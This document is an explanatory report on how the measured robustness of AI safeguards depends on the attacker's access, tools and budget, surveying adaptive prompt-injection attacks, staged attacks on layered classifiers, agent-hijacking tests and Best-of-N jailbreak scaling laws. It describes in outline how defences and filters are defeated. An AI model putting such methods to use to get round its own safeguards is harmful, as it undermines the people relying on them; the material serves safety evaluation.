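# How the measured robustness of AI safeguards depends on the attacker's skill, tools and effort

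## What is being measured when a safeguard is called robust?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, in recent products, operate other software. The companies try to keep customers from using the models for harm, such as planning a cyberattack or building a weapon. A safeguard is a technical measure meant to prevent such harm, and it is robust to the extent that it keeps working when someone tries to defeat it. Developers and outside testers measure robustness by attacking the safeguard, and they usually report the percentage of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded. That percentage depends not only on the safeguard but also on who attacked it, with what tools and for how long.

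### Safeguards and the attacks on them

In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. Adversarial training is a more demanding version in which the developer constructs attacks that succeed, then trains the model to withstand them. A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into harmless and harmful. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Monitors look for signs of misuse in a user's conversations, the model's internal computations or its written reasoning, so that the developer can step in.

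Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review these methods in the *International AI Safety Report* and find gaps in all of them. Adversarial training needs specific examples of failure, so it lags behind attackers. Classifiers need extra computation and some attacks get past them, while some misuse is hard for a monitor to detect. Developers therefore often combine several safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. Testing a model with its classifiers switched off is different from testing the finished product, because in the product a request that gets past the refusal training may still be blocked by the output classifier.

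The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines safeguards even more broadly. It includes "system safeguards", which stop a person with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system; "access safeguards", which keep attackers from gaining access; and "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other two effective over time. Most attack results concern system safeguards, so they don't show how soon the developer would have closed the attacker's account.

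The attacks fall into two families. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. For example, a model that sorts someone's email might follow a planted instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They use "prompt injection" more broadly, calling the third-party attack "indirect" and some attacks by the user "direct".

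A red team is a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, on behalf of its owner or an outside evaluator. They may work by hand, write programs that search for attacks, or use one language model to attack another.

### The attack success rate

A tester takes a list of requests that the safeguard ought to block, applies an attack to each and collects the responses. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether each response is a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts the attacker's goals, not individual attacks. An attacker may make hundreds of attempts at one goal, and under many scoring rules one successful attempt is enough for the goal to count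 as a success. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

The number of attempts, N, is one part of the attack budget, which limits the attempts, queries, computation, money or hours an attacker may use. It can greatly change the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a request on which each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Over 392 independent attempts, the number one published study allowed, the chance of at least one success is 98%. A tester could honestly report either figure for the same safeguard. Bengio and colleagues chart the rate at which prompt injections succeed within ten attempts, for models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Success rates fell over that period but remained relatively high. The ten-attempt limit is part of that finding, because a determined attacker could try more times.

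Measured robustness also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. An automated judge scores about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it labels more harmless responses as harmful for the first system and misses more harmful ones for the second. The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

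Then there is the access level, meaning what the attacker can see or change. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three settings:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's parameters (its "weights"), can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output.
- Black-box with scores: the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs as well as the output itself.
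- Black-box with outputs only: the attacker sees the finished text and nothing else.

Scores help an attacker because two refusals may look identical even though the model came much closer to complying in one of them. An attacker who can see this difference knows which attempt to build on. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of "grey-box" attackers between those with full knowledge of a model and those with almost none. Such attackers might know a model's architecture but not its parameters.

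An ordinary chatbot customer sees only the finished text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, has white-box access to it. But Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can use an open-weight model's gradients to develop an attack and then try it on a closed model, where it sometimes also works.

A success rate therefore depends on more than the safeguard. In their notation, Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the target system, the attack method, the judge, the kinds of request and the test conditions, including the attacker's resources. Changing any of these may change the rate even if the safeguard stays the same.

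A safeguard's measured robustness depends partly on the attacker. In government testing, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks, a form of prompt injection against models that act on a user's behalf, much better than its predecessor. NIST reports that when its AI centre, CAISI, then tried new attacks developed specifically for the upgraded model, the measured success rate "increased dramatically". The model had improved against the old attacks, but that improvement was a poor guide to what a new attacker could do. For this reason, evaluators distinguish static attacks, which are fixed in advance, from adaptive attacks, which are designed against the safeguard under test.

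### What a failed attack proves

One response containing the blocked help establishes that a safeguard can fail, and other people can inspect that response. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which doesn't require measuring how often attacks succeed. A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with a particular set of tools and a particular budget, did not get through.

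Researchers met the problem earlier with image classifiers, programs that label pictures and that an attacker can fool by altering a few pixels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and nobody can try every attack. Random testing doesn't help much, because an attacker deliberately searches for the rare inputs that random tests are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

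A little notation makes the asymmetry exact. Fix an access level, a budget and a list of requests, and let *S* be the set of all attacks that these permit. The true vulnerability, *V*, is the share of requests for which at least one attack in *S* succeeds. A red team tries only some of these attacks, a smaller set *T*. Every request that an attack in *T* breaks is also a request that an attack in *S* breaks, so

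ASR(*T*) ≤ *V*.

The measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the true rate, unless the judge has counted failed attacks as successes. The test alone cannot show how far the measured rate falls below the true one.

A red team's success rate is a floor for attackers with the same or greater means, but not necessarily for weaker ones. A developer's own staff, with access to the weights and months to work, may break a safeguard that no customer would get past, and their success rate would then overstate the danger from customers. The more common worry is that testing understates the danger. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what actors with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could do.

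The red team's equipment heavily influences what goes into *T*. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team to test its vault. The bank may give the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone who would persuade an employee to open the door. A team with lockpicks learns nothing about the staff, and the lockpicks might even arouse suspicion and spoil an attempt at persuasion. If the vault stays locked, the bank has evidence that it can resist burglars but may wrongly assume that it is also safe from persuasion.

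Software tools similarly limit what a red team can find. CSET surveyed 23 resources for testing AI systems, 18 of which could run tests on a model directly. Some are ready-made benchmarks that send a fixed set of prompts. They are convenient but may miss weaknesses that appear only over a long conversation or when the attacker adjusts to the replies. Others are frameworks in which testers code their own attacks. A team without programmers may therefore be limited to testing for the weaknesses that a tool's makers had in mind. More than half of the tools used an AI model as the judge, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgments were.

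Testers can at least check whether an attack was strong enough for its failure to be evidence of robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), another work on image classifiers, proposes a check similar to the positive control in a laboratory experiment. Testers alter the defence so that it is certain to have a weakness, then run the original attack on the altered version. If the attack misses the known weakness, its failure against the real defence deserves little trust. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because it rules out a useless attack but a better one may still exist.

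### What to assume about the attacker

Nobody can try every attack, so a tester has to decide what kind of attacker to assume, starting with how much that attacker knows. The customary assumption in security is that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. It goes back to an 1883 article on military cryptography by August Kerckhoffs. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists his six requirements for a cipher, one of which is that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

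Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to rely on keeping a defence's design secret, even where outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs. A defender may keep some things secret if they are easy to replace and attackers cannot extract them by querying the system. A language model's hidden prompt can fail the second condition. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of such prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

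An attacker can know how a safeguard is designed without having the model's weights. For example, they may know that a chatbot has an output classifier but see only its refusals. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recommend white-box testing, arguing that a defence that withstands an attacker with complete knowledge will also withstand one with less. This is true for the best possible white-box attacker, but not for every white-box method. Some defences distort the gradients, so attacks that rely on them fail, but an attacker who only queries the model and observes its answers can get through.

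The other decision is how many resources to give the attacker, and evaluators make it with one of two questions in mind. The first is whether anyone can break the safeguard at all. Nasr and colleagues explicitly choose this question, and they give their attackers large amounts of computation so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limited resources. They accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but they do not count a defence among these if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours.

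The alternative is to measure how much effort a break takes, which older fields of security call the work factor. A yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish a safeguard that a novice defeats in ten minutes from one that takes a team of specialists several months, and for a company worried about novices, that difference may be the whole value of the safeguard. The difference matters less if one person does the hard work and publishes the result for others to copy. But it explains why the AI Security Institute advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions when they set out what their safeguards must prevent.

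## How much do results change when the attack is designed for the defence?

Image classifier researchers faced this question years before chatbots became a target. Those who designed defences against altered images often tested them with attacks that were weak or unsuited to the defence, then reported that the attacks failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke several defences that relied on distorting gradients. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke a newer group of defences in 2020. The same year Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that testers can run without tuning. It gave the field a common minimum standard, although a fixed set can still miss a weakness specific to one defence.

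Nasr and colleagues think that testing of language models is now worse than testing of image classifiers was a decade ago. Designers commonly test a safeguard against a list of old jailbreaks, or against a generic attack algorithm that is given little computation and isn't adapted to the safeguard. Language models also lack an equivalent of AutoAttack, an automated attack used to test image classifiers. With images, an algorithm that needs little computation finds attacks better than any person can. With text, the automatic methods are slow and unreliable, and skilled people working by trial and error regularly do better. One well-known gradient method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to produce a string of 20 tokens (word fragments).

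### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published attacks on 12 defences, most of which had near-zero success rates in their designers' own tests. The defences work in four ways:

- Prompting: Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
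- Training: the designers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that look for attacks.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Each proposed attacks, scored the results, and kept and revised the most promising attempts. The researchers used the gradient attacker only on RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that they kept training to earn higher scores, and they showed it the methods section of the defence's paper. The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts and another model to grade each one from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an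 online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

Most of the defences stopped few of the attacks designed for them. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, a test environment in which a model handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading planted instructions. The search attack raised that rate to 96%. Against Spotlighting, the success rate rose from about 1% to above 95%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it switched the model from its assigned task to the attacker's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model. When protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the four filters let through about 90% or more of the search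 attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

An attacker can tailor an attack to a defence by learning from repeated attempts or by knowing how the defence works, and against MELON, repeated attempts contributed more to the attack's success. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model attempts the same actions again. The search attack, which revises its attempts in response to feedback, succeeded 76% of the time on one model without any information about this check. Full knowledge of the design raised the rate to 95%, so keeping the design secret helped a little.

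The famous contrasts also depend on which model the defence protects. Spotlighting's 1% comes from a test in which it protected MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. The full results from Nasr and colleagues for two other models give a fairer picture:

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
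| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so a new filter tested on that model with that attack would have got a perfect score whether or not it worked. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON each cut the static attack's success rate from 30% to zero, but they cut the search attack's success rate only from 100% to 71% and 89%, respectively. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

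Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences make a model no more robust, but Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Chance may explain part of this drop, since the attack had one run per case and they report high variance between runs. They believe more runs would break GPT-5 Mini under any of these defences, but they did not test this.

The search attack broke 69% of the 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both it and the human contestants attempted, while the contestants collectively broke all of them. A combination counted as broken by the contestants if any one of up to several hundred people succeeded. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search attack did. The comparison is largely between a crowd and a single automated run, so the gap between 69% and 100% is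 weaker evidence of human skill than it appears.

### Attacking a layered defence

Developers can combine several safeguards instead of relying on one. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a pipeline they built from open-weight models, in which a 14-billion-parameter model had an input classifier and an output classifier. They first tried an existing attack that rewords requests persuasively, with 40 attempts at each request. Its success rate was 0% on a set of requests that have no innocent use.

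They then designed a staged attack, which finds a way past each component separately and combines the results. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests. Both attacks used the same rewording method against the central model, so the difference came from the extra work on the classifiers. The staged attack was less effective than the original against the model alone, so a tester who ranked the two attacks that way would have chosen the one that fails completely against the pipeline.

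To carry out the staged attack, the attacker needed to know which component had blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues note that the API for Claude Opus 4 revealed this at the time. Hiding it would make the attack harder but would not fully solve the problem. In another test, they developed the attack with full access to a substitute pipeline, then used it on the target without any prior interaction, and it still succeeded 33% of the time.

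Neither figure is an estimate for a commercial product. The pipeline used small models, which probably made it easier to break. But the researchers set its classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defence. Few companies could impose that rate on their customers. The output classifier checked the answer without the conversation around it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later design from Anthropic, uses classifiers that evaluate an answer in context so that disguised content is easier to catch. McKenzie and colleagues had avoided classifiers that read both sides of the conversation because an input that gets past the first classifier might get past those as well.

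### The agent-hijacking tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute), reports the results of the government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the model in 11% of cases, and the strongest new attack did so in 81%.

An attacker who tunes an attack to each test case may only be exploiting quirks of that case, so the experiment's red-teamers, from CAISI and its British counterpart, developed their attacks on a random sample of office tasks and measured success on tasks they had set aside. The attacks also worked in the three other AgentDojo environments, which cover travel, banking and workplace chat. The red team had found a weakness in the model that did not depend on the details of the task, so a real attacker could exploit it without knowing exactly what the victim had asked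 for.

The 81% is for a single attempt per case. With 25 attempts instead of one, CAISI's average attack success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80%.

### What ordinary attackers could do

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plentiful computing power and gave the search attack the filters' confidence scores as well as their decisions, so these experiments don't measure how often an ordinary criminal or a curious customer would succeed. The team also warns that its numbers may not be comparable across defences, because it followed each designer's own test set-up. PIGuard's 71% and StruQ's 100% come from different tasks, models and attacks, so they don't show that either defence is better.

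Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, but they left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. An attack on such a system would be certain to fail on most of the chosen tasks, because the planted text arrives too late to change the plan. These systems suit a limited range of tasks, but their absence means the result cannot be generalised to every possible design.

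The researchers respond to the complaint about resources by saying that they set out to test whether a defence can be broken at all, and they leave the search for attacks that need fewer resources to future work. Many of their successful attacks nevertheless seem to have needed few resources. When the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 13 with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting. These medians exclude failed searches, and the reinforcement-learning attacks needed far more work, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.

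The confidence scores are a more serious advantage against Model Armor than against the other three filters, because Model Armor is proprietary and an outsider would not normally have its scores. The other three are small classifiers of a common type, which an attacker could run on their own computer to read the scores.

The human contest is closer to the conditions an outside attacker would face. Nobody told the contestants which model they were attacking or that a defence might be present, and their attacks still succeeded. However, they could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it worked. An attacker who plants instructions in a stranger's email sees much less, though they could practise on an account of their own first.

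Most individual submissions to the contest failed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place. In the Spotlighting challenge, the defence seemed to make Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable, with the success rate rising from 28.8% to 43.7%. These rates don't reliably show how often a beginner would succeed, because the scoring rewarded short attacks and contestants kept resubmitting trimmed versions of ones that already worked. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and call them a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

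In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) provide better evidence about attackers with modest means. They adapted two published jailbreak methods to prompt injection and tested them on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. The better method was a search guided by GPT-5 that needed only the target's outputs and took about 0.6 hours per run when tailoring an attack to one case. Its success rate was about 45% against a small open-weight model and about 5% against GPT-5. Across four separate runs, a version that produces reusable attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs against GPT-5, so a patient attacker with ordinary tools could still break the stronger model in some cases.

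Access to the target mattered a great deal. Hofer and colleagues tried gradient attacks that had worked on the small model, unchanged, on other models. The success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who can experiment only on a small model at home may therefore fail against a leading commercial one.

Attacks can transfer more easily from robust models to weaker ones than the other way round. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though much more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. An unskilled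 attacker's chances therefore depend partly on whether someone skilled has already broken a strong model and shared the attack. A developer who learns of such an attack early may be able to block it before it spreads.

### Defences tested adaptively in 2026

Some developers have since made adaptive attacks part of building a model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defending models while those models learned to resist it. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6. This differs from training on a fixed list of old attacks because the attacker had to find new methods as the defending models improved.

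GPT-5.6 did much better than the defences of 2025. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack it in scenarios from an earlier public contest, which differed from those used to train GPT-Red. GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%, even though it could query the model repeatedly and OpenAI had left out the product's other protections. None of the attacks that people had written for the contest worked when the researchers replayed them. GPT-5.6 did less well on sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, where its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

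The attacker that tested GPT-5.6 also supplied its training attacks, so the result below 4% may not carry over to an attacker that uses different methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack GPT-Red does not consider. The replayed human attacks come from another source, but they are a static test because people wrote them for older models.

Google DeepMind's newest results show that the gap between static and adaptive tests can still be large. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public human contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and can make 320 queries between them. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 13%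 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within all 320. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested, and the attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios on each of the others within 320 queries.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without the protections that surround them in Google's products. Their attacker also tried to make the model take an irrelevant and often harmless action, such as logging made-up health readings. They chose such goals to measure whether a model follows planted instructions at all, separately from whether it can detect a criminal request. A model that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger. The 34% does not show that Gemini 4 Argon is weaker than GPT-5.6, because the two teams used different attackers, scenarios and scoring. Kurakin and colleagues count a scenario as broken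 if any query succeeds, while Wallace and colleagues average success across attempts.

Outsiders will struggle to settle such comparisons because they can't run most adaptive attackers on new models. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most teams keep these attackers private for fear of misuse. The one reproducible open-source attacker they found broke only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's surrounding protections switched on, while a version of their own attacker broke 6 within 25 queries. Both tests were adaptive despite their different results, so readers can learn little about an attack's strength from the word "adaptive" in a safety report.

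Smaller projects run into the same difficulty. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses six adaptive attacks, three based on search and three on reinforcement learning, and finds that they succeed more often than static attacks against every type of defence it compares. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a separate attacker for each target model. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist prompt injection, reports trying a published adaptive attack that learns from its successes. The attack's score stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper claims robustness only to static attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

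Another approach is to enforce rules outside the model, so that an attacker who fools the model still cannot make it do something forbidden. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, which tried to get Progent to widen its permissions, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

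That is encouraging but weak evidence, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the static one is probably not a good attack. The researchers suspect that disguising the instruction also made the model less likely to follow it. They tested one hand-written attack on a small model, and they work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

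The clearest success of 2026 was on a narrower task, stopping attackers from extracting secrets planted in a system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings on, leaked all the secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. Only a filter in the application's own code held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. An application that has a list of its secrets can search every answer for them before the user sees it. No comparable list exists of all the ways to explain how to make a weapon, so a filter against that kind of misuse has to classify answers by their meaning, and an attacker can try to get a harmful answer misclassified.

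## How does success grow with the number of attempts?

An attack's success rate can rise sharply with more attempts, as it did when Google DeepMind's team of agents attacked Gemini 4 Argon. A patient attacker may make far more attempts than testers can, so researchers have looked for a rule that predicts success over many attempts from results over a few.

The simplest rule assumes that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, p, whatever happened before. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

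1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, the attacker's chance of success is about 63% after 100 attempts.

### Why averages mislead

That formula applies to a single request, but the attack success rate is an average over a list of requests, some much harder to break than others. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is again 1%, but ASR@100 is only about 43%, and more attempts can never raise the success rate above 50%. The table shows three lists that have the same average success rate when a tester makes one attempt per request.

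| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% on half the requests, zero on the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% on a tenth of the requests, zero on the rest | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

Real defences differ in the same way. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two defences for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. SAGE, which tells the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. A separate classifier stopped 95.6%, so it let through about 20 times as many. Yet the attacker succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. The classifier's failures all came from those ten requests, on which attempts succeeded almost half the time. If the failures had been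 spread evenly, the attacker would have succeeded on nearly all 100 requests.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of SAGE's weakness to its design. The model produces its safety verdict and its answer in one partly random response, so every new attempt gets a new verdict. They recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same input. They did not measure how many harmless requests such a check would refuse.

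### The Best-of-N power law

The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which tested an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one gets a harmful answer or a set number of attempts is reached. The attack doesn't use earlier failures to choose the next version, and it requires access only to the model's outputs. The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them when each was asked once, unaltered. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and 78% with 10,000.

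For most of the models, the results fitted a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b).

The constants *a* and *b* differ from model to model. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Under the formula, every tenfold increase in attempts then cuts this share by the same factor. If *b* is 0.3, for example, the share halves each time. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at the end of each run, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and they were consistently too low for the models on which the attack succeeded most often.

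*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law using the same data. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase. The average over all requests falls much more slowly, as a power law, because the list contains many requests with a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

After N attempts, the attacker has probably broken most requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/N, and few of those with p well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to N^(−b), which is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions an average over the list of requests can follow a power law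 only if the list has such a tail of hard requests.

This explains why Llama 3 8B did not fit a power law. Its success rate rose faster than any power law, and the attack broke every request within its budget. No request on the list was nearly unbreakable for that model, so nothing slowed the rise in the average success rate.

When an attacker has a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, quickly if the request is easy and slowly if it is hard. The attacker can use the power law only to estimate how likely the request is to be easy. They could learn more by trying it on another model, because Hughes and colleagues found that requests that are hard on one model tend to be hard on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

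Many of the successes were partly luck. When the team resent the successful prompts, the share of harmful answers ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. A prompt that works 46% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in five tries, but only a 2% chance of working all five times. ASR@N suits an attacker who needs only one answer, but the stricter measure is more relevant to someone who wants a jailbreak that works whenever they use it.

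### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and a small α puts many requests close to zero. For large N, the assumption gives

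1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α).

Here C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. To use the method, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that best explain the counts. The most accurate version of SABER in most of the team's tests then takes the measured ASR@n as its starting point:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

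Suppose ASR@100 is 40% and α is 0.4. After 100 attempts, 60% of the requests remain unbroken. Ten times as many attempts would multiply that share by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.4, leaving about 24% unbroken. The predicted ASR@1,000 is therefore about 76%.

Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models with two judges, making 12 combinations. They ran 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to measure the true success rates, then used SABER to predict ASR@1,000 from only 100 attempts per request. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The largest error was about 6 points, a forecast of 83% when the true rate was 89%.

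The baseline was weak. It assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A Beta distribution is more reasonable because it still allows some chance of success. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is 9% before any testing and 0.4% after 100 failures. An attacker with another 900 attempts may well succeed.

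The Beta distribution passed the team's goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests seemed to break almost always or almost never. The basic model also implies that every request breaks given enough attempts. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which some share of requests, π, is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. A small test can't reliably measure that limit, because 100 failed attempts in a row are almost equally likely for an unbreakable request and for one that breaks once in 100,000 attempts.

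Testers can improve such forecasts by spreading their attempts over more requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions imply that Best-of-N, which uses random alterations, succeeds about 15% of the time on the first attempt, while ADV-LLM, which uses a specially trained model, succeeds 27% of the time. Best-of-N was ahead by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. ADV-LLM's early successes came largely from requests that were easy for it, and it made slower progress on the rest.

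### Counting the attempts a break needs

SABER can also estimate how many attempts per request an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, τ. Feng and colleagues call this number Budget@τ:

Budget@τ ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

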